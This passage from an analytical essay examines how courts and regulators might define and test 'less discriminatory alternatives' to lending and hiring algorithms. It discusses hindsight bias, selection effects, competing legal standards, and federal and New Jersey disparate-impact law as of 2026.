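4. Someone with both sets of records can nearly always find a model that looks better on them than the firm's model does.

The fourth premise rests partly on the lookup table described earlier, which no court would accept as an alternative. But Laufer and colleagues point out that no clear line separates such a table from ordinary models. Nearest-neighbour models and large enough neural networks are also perfectly accurate on their training data. The third premise holds only if the plaintiff obtains the firm's records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties must hand over evidence. Without those records, the plaintiff may struggle to build any alternative.

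A plaintiff can also benefit from hindsight when proposing an ordinary model. Laufer and colleagues describe a firm with two models that look the same before deployment, one of which later proves less discriminatory. Suppose the lender's versions 12 and 57 are equally accurate and both have a 9-point gap on the evaluation data, so the lender picks version 12 at random. Among the next 20,000 applicants, half from each group, version 12 has a gap of 11 points and version 57 would have had a gap of 8. A rejected applicant can now present version 57 as an LDA, although nobody could have known beforehand that it would do better.

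The plaintiff's task gets easier as the number of tied versions grows. If 100 versions had tied, the lender would have had a 1 percent chance of picking the one with the smallest gap among the new applicants. Some of the apparent improvement would be noise. Suppose all 100 have the same true gap and any two give different decisions for 10 percent of applicants. With 1,000 applicants per group, the version with the smallest measured gap would still appear about 2.5 points better than the lender's, on average. With 100,000 per group, the difference would be about 0.25 points. Laufer and colleagues call this a form of D-hacking, done here by the plaintiff instead of the firm.

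### Three possible standards

A court could remove the hindsight problem by measuring both accuracy and disparity on the firm's development data. The firm would then know in advance what it had to beat. But an overfitted model could then count as an alternative, such as the linear model for German Credit that approved nearly two thirds of the defaulters in Gillis and colleagues' test data. No lender should have to use that model or defend against a claim based on it.

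Another option is to measure accuracy on development data and disparity on deployment data, using each dataset for what it can measure. In an August 2024 version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues called this definition "nearly vacuous" because the plaintiff can choose the alternative after seeing the results.

The revised paper proposes a third standard, under which a candidate model is an LDA if it is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly lower disparity in selection rates. A projection is a forecast for people neither side has seen. For two models of the same type, Laufer and colleagues would usually base it on measurements from one representative dataset, since nothing else distinguishes the models. For models of different types, a court would also have to consider how complex each model is and how much data its developer had,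 because a complex model is more likely to overfit.

This is the best of the three definitions, but both pieces of advice need correcting. A court can use measured gaps to judge which of two similar models is probably better, but the selection effect exaggerates the advantage of a model that someone picked because its gap looked small. The court should correct for this exaggeration before deciding whether the reduction is significant, as the definition requires. Complexity is also a weak guide. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge recent research suggesting that very large models can generalise well. In Hays and colleagues' mortgage experiments, boosted trees were more accurate and less discriminatory than logistic regression, so a court that distrusted complex alternatives might have rejected the better model.

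Laufer and colleagues fall back on such rules of thumb because they say a court has no held-out data. This is too pessimistic, at least for disparity, because applications keep arriving during a lawsuit. If the plaintiff names an alternative in June, applications from July onward are new to both sides, and comparing approval gaps on them requires no repayment records. An alternative that looked better only by chance would tend to lose its advantage on the new applications. For accuracy, the firm could seal some of its records before training any model, and the court could open them once the plaintiff had committed to an alternative. The sealed records would still cover only past borrowers, and they would be new to both sides only the first time they were used.

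| Standard | Is version 57 an LDA? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and disparity measured on development data | No | An overfitted model can qualify |
| Accuracy measured on development data, disparity on deployment data | Yes | The plaintiff can pick the winner afterwards |
| Both projected from development data | No | It ignores what the firm has learned since |
| Both projected from all the data | Yes, if 3 points is a significant reduction | The firm may be liable for something it could not foresee |

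### Blame, correction and encouragement

The answers in the last two rows differ because Laufer and colleagues' definition does not specify which data the projection should use. They say the choice depends on what the court is trying to achieve.

To establish whether a firm discriminated in the past, Laufer and colleagues would judge it on development data. Deployment data describe the people the lender actually refused, and version 57 would have produced a smaller gap among them, but picking version 12 was not a mistake given what the lender knew. Laufer and colleagues would also use development data if the aim is to encourage firms to search, because a firm can prepare only for a test that it can run in advance.

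If the aim is to improve future decisions, the court should use all the available data. With 10,000 applicants per group, and versions 12 and 57 giving different decisions for 10 percent of them, the 3-point difference between the versions has a standard error of about 0.45 points. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and version 57 is the better choice for next year unless the applicants change.

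One lawsuit can serve all these aims, and Laufer and colleagues leave the conflict for courts to resolve. The conflict is much easier to resolve if a court decides separately whether the lender owes anything for past refusals and whether it must now switch models. The lender could then owe nothing for having chosen version 12 but still have to replace it.

The wording of employment law might support a similar approach. Black, Koepke and colleagues explain that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act makes an employer liable if a plaintiff demonstrates an alternative practice and the employer "refuses to adopt" it. Read literally, this would make an employer liable for keeping version 12 after seeing the evidence for version 57, but not for originally choosing version 12. The reading is uncertain because Congress defined the alternative by reference to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, which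 was itself unclear. This reading also would not help people whom the employer rejected before it learned of the alternative.

### Judging the search or judging the model

The August 2024 version of Laufer and colleagues' paper, titled *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, set a standard for the firm's conduct. The firm had to make a "reasonable search", for which Laufer and colleagues offered three guidelines:

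- If models differ only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, the firm may reasonably pick the one with the best balance of utility and disparity before deployment.
- The firm does not have to know what later applicants will be like. A plaintiff can still object that its data were unrepresentative, for instance if it trained a model in one country and used it in another.
- No general rule can say which type of model a firm should use, so courts must settle disputes about this case by case.

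The revised definition judges the alternative model instead, so the two standards can disagree when a firm's effort and its results don't match. A careful firm that missed a better model would pass the 2024 standard, but it could lose under the revised one once a plaintiff found that model, even if the court used only development data. A careless firm that happened to deploy a model nobody can improve would fail the 2024 standard and pass the revised one. The 2024 standard is fairer for assigning blame, while the revised one is more useful for deciding which model a firm should use from now on.

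The 2024 version also warned that an alternative can narrow a gap while leaving consumers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group. If a model lowers approval rates from 60 and 48 percent to 50 and 45, the gap falls from 12 points to 5, but the lender refuses more people in both groups. Such a model could satisfy the revised definition, which covers only accuracy and disparity. A court should therefore look at each group's approval rate as well as the gap.

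### Models that a firm considered and rejected

Even a firm that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, as Laufer and colleagues' held-out tests showed. Penalising such rejections would do the most harm to firms that run the largest searches. It would also give firms a reason not to record the models they tried, since plaintiffs could use the record as evidence.

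A firm deserves blame if it rejected a model that looked clearly better at the time. Suppose its records show two equally accurate models with gaps of 7 and 12 points on a large, untouched test set, and it deployed the one with the 12-point gap without a good reason. That was a bad decision even if the two models later perform the same.

### Is "reasonable" too vague?

A firm could fairly complain that "reasonably projected" is too vague to act on. Laufer and colleagues say that a full account of the standard is beyond their paper, and they hope legal scholars will develop it. The Upstart dispute over 4.8 points of error, for example, remains unresolved.

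However, discrimination law already depends on judgements like this. Black, Gillis and Hall note that the Supreme Court has refused to say how many standard deviations make a disparity significant, and that in 2023 the Department of Housing and Urban Development declined to set statistical thresholds. The best-known numerical test in employment, the "four-fifths" rule, flags a selection rate below 80 percent of the comparison group's, but courts treat it as a rule of thumb.

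Regulators could make the standard more precise by setting a minimum reduction in disparity and a maximum loss of accuracy, and by requiring interval estimates of both changes from data not used in the search. Courts would still have to judge whether those data represent future applicants.

### Proposals for making fairness claims robust

Black, Gillis and Hall want regulators to require evidence that a firm's fairness results will generalise, much as courts have long tested plaintiffs' evidence. A plaintiff must rule out chance, choose a suitable comparison group and show that the disparity is substantial. Since *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court housing case, the plaintiff must also show a robust causal link between the disparity and the defendant's policy.

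Besides the stress tests, cross-validation, record-keeping and testing plans described earlier, they make these recommendations:

- Firms should calculate confidence intervals for disparity. They should also adapt training methods that keep a model accurate when the population changes, so that these methods protect fairness too.
- A vendor that sells one model to many users should provide a simple tool for measuring disparity on each user's own data. If the chosen measure requires outcomes, the tool should help users label a small sample.
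- Firms should report exploratory results separately from final ones.

The vendor tool is the most useful of these for finding out what happens after deployment, because it measures disparity among the people the model affects. But regulators would also need to require users to run the old model on the same applicants to measure the retained advantage.

Earlier federal guidance included some similar ideas. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) called for continued disparity testing after deployment, but Black, Gillis and Hall found little detail on what that should involve. They also found that federal documents often called for developers to show that a model's accuracy or safety was robust, but not its fairness. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) encouraged lenders to revalidate their credit models periodically to maintain predictive ability. A lender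 could do so and still miss a growing gap in approval rates between demographic groups.

### The law in late 2026

An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The agency reasons that the Act lacks the wording about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes, but acknowledges that congressional reports from the 1970s support the opposite view.

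The Supreme Court has never decided the question, so judges could still disagree with the CFPB. Two lawsuits challenge the rule, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the legal battle as ongoing. One suit asks a federal court in the District of Columbia to strike down the rule, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the other in Massachusetts on October 29, Rouzer reports. The FTC has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

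Housing and employment law are harder for agencies to change. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. Because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) concludes that many mortgage lenders still face the risk of disparate-impact claims, and that the CFPB's change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

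Agencies can still withdraw their guidance. The federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) require employers to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives as part of justifying a hiring test, according to Black, Koepke and colleagues, who want a similar duty for algorithms. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines. These appear to be the *Uniform Guidelines*.

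| Decision | Does an LDA still have legal force? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Home loans and rentals | Yes | Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 |
| Hiring | Yes | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991 |
| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | Disputed under federal law | ECOA, with the CFPB's new reading under challenge |
| Housing, home loans and hiring in New Jersey | Yes, under state law as well | State rules in effect since December 2025 |

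New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) prohibit practices that have a disparate impact, unless the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest and no less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same interest. In hiring, the applicant must show that such an alternative exists, but in housing and housing finance the landlord or lender must show that there is none. A certificate from Hays and colleagues' stopping rule or a lower bound from an exact search could help a lender show this, although each covers only the models that the lender chose to search.

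The original proposal required an alternative to be "equally effective". The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and its bar association asked for this phrase to be removed, according to the notice of adoption from the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (2025). The Division did so, explaining that an alternative need not match the challenged practice in every respect, the National Law Review reports. A slightly less accurate model might therefore count in New Jersey, though it would not meet Laufer and colleagues' definition.

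The New Jersey rules do not settle which data should decide. They cover practices that "actually or predictably" harm a protected group disproportionately, so a complainant can rely on results or on a forecast, and can challenge a policy that a firm has finalised but not yet used. Both sides need evidence that is "not hypothetical or speculative", but the rules leave whether an alternative exists to be decided case by case. If a mortgage lender had picked version 12, the text would support arguments on both sides. The lender could present evidence, as the rules allow, of which options it considered and why it chose that one, and the plaintiff could reply that version 57 exists and has a smaller gap.

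Neither the federal laws described here nor New Jersey's provisions on housing, lending and hiring require a firm to test an alternative on new data after adopting it. Under the closest provision, which covers automated hiring tools, a tool may have a disparate impact if the employer has not adequately tested it and shown, before use, that it does not harm protected groups. An employer could satisfy this with one test on data from past applicants. But new applicants can still bring a claim if the tool later produces a gap among them, so the employer has a reason to keep measuring.
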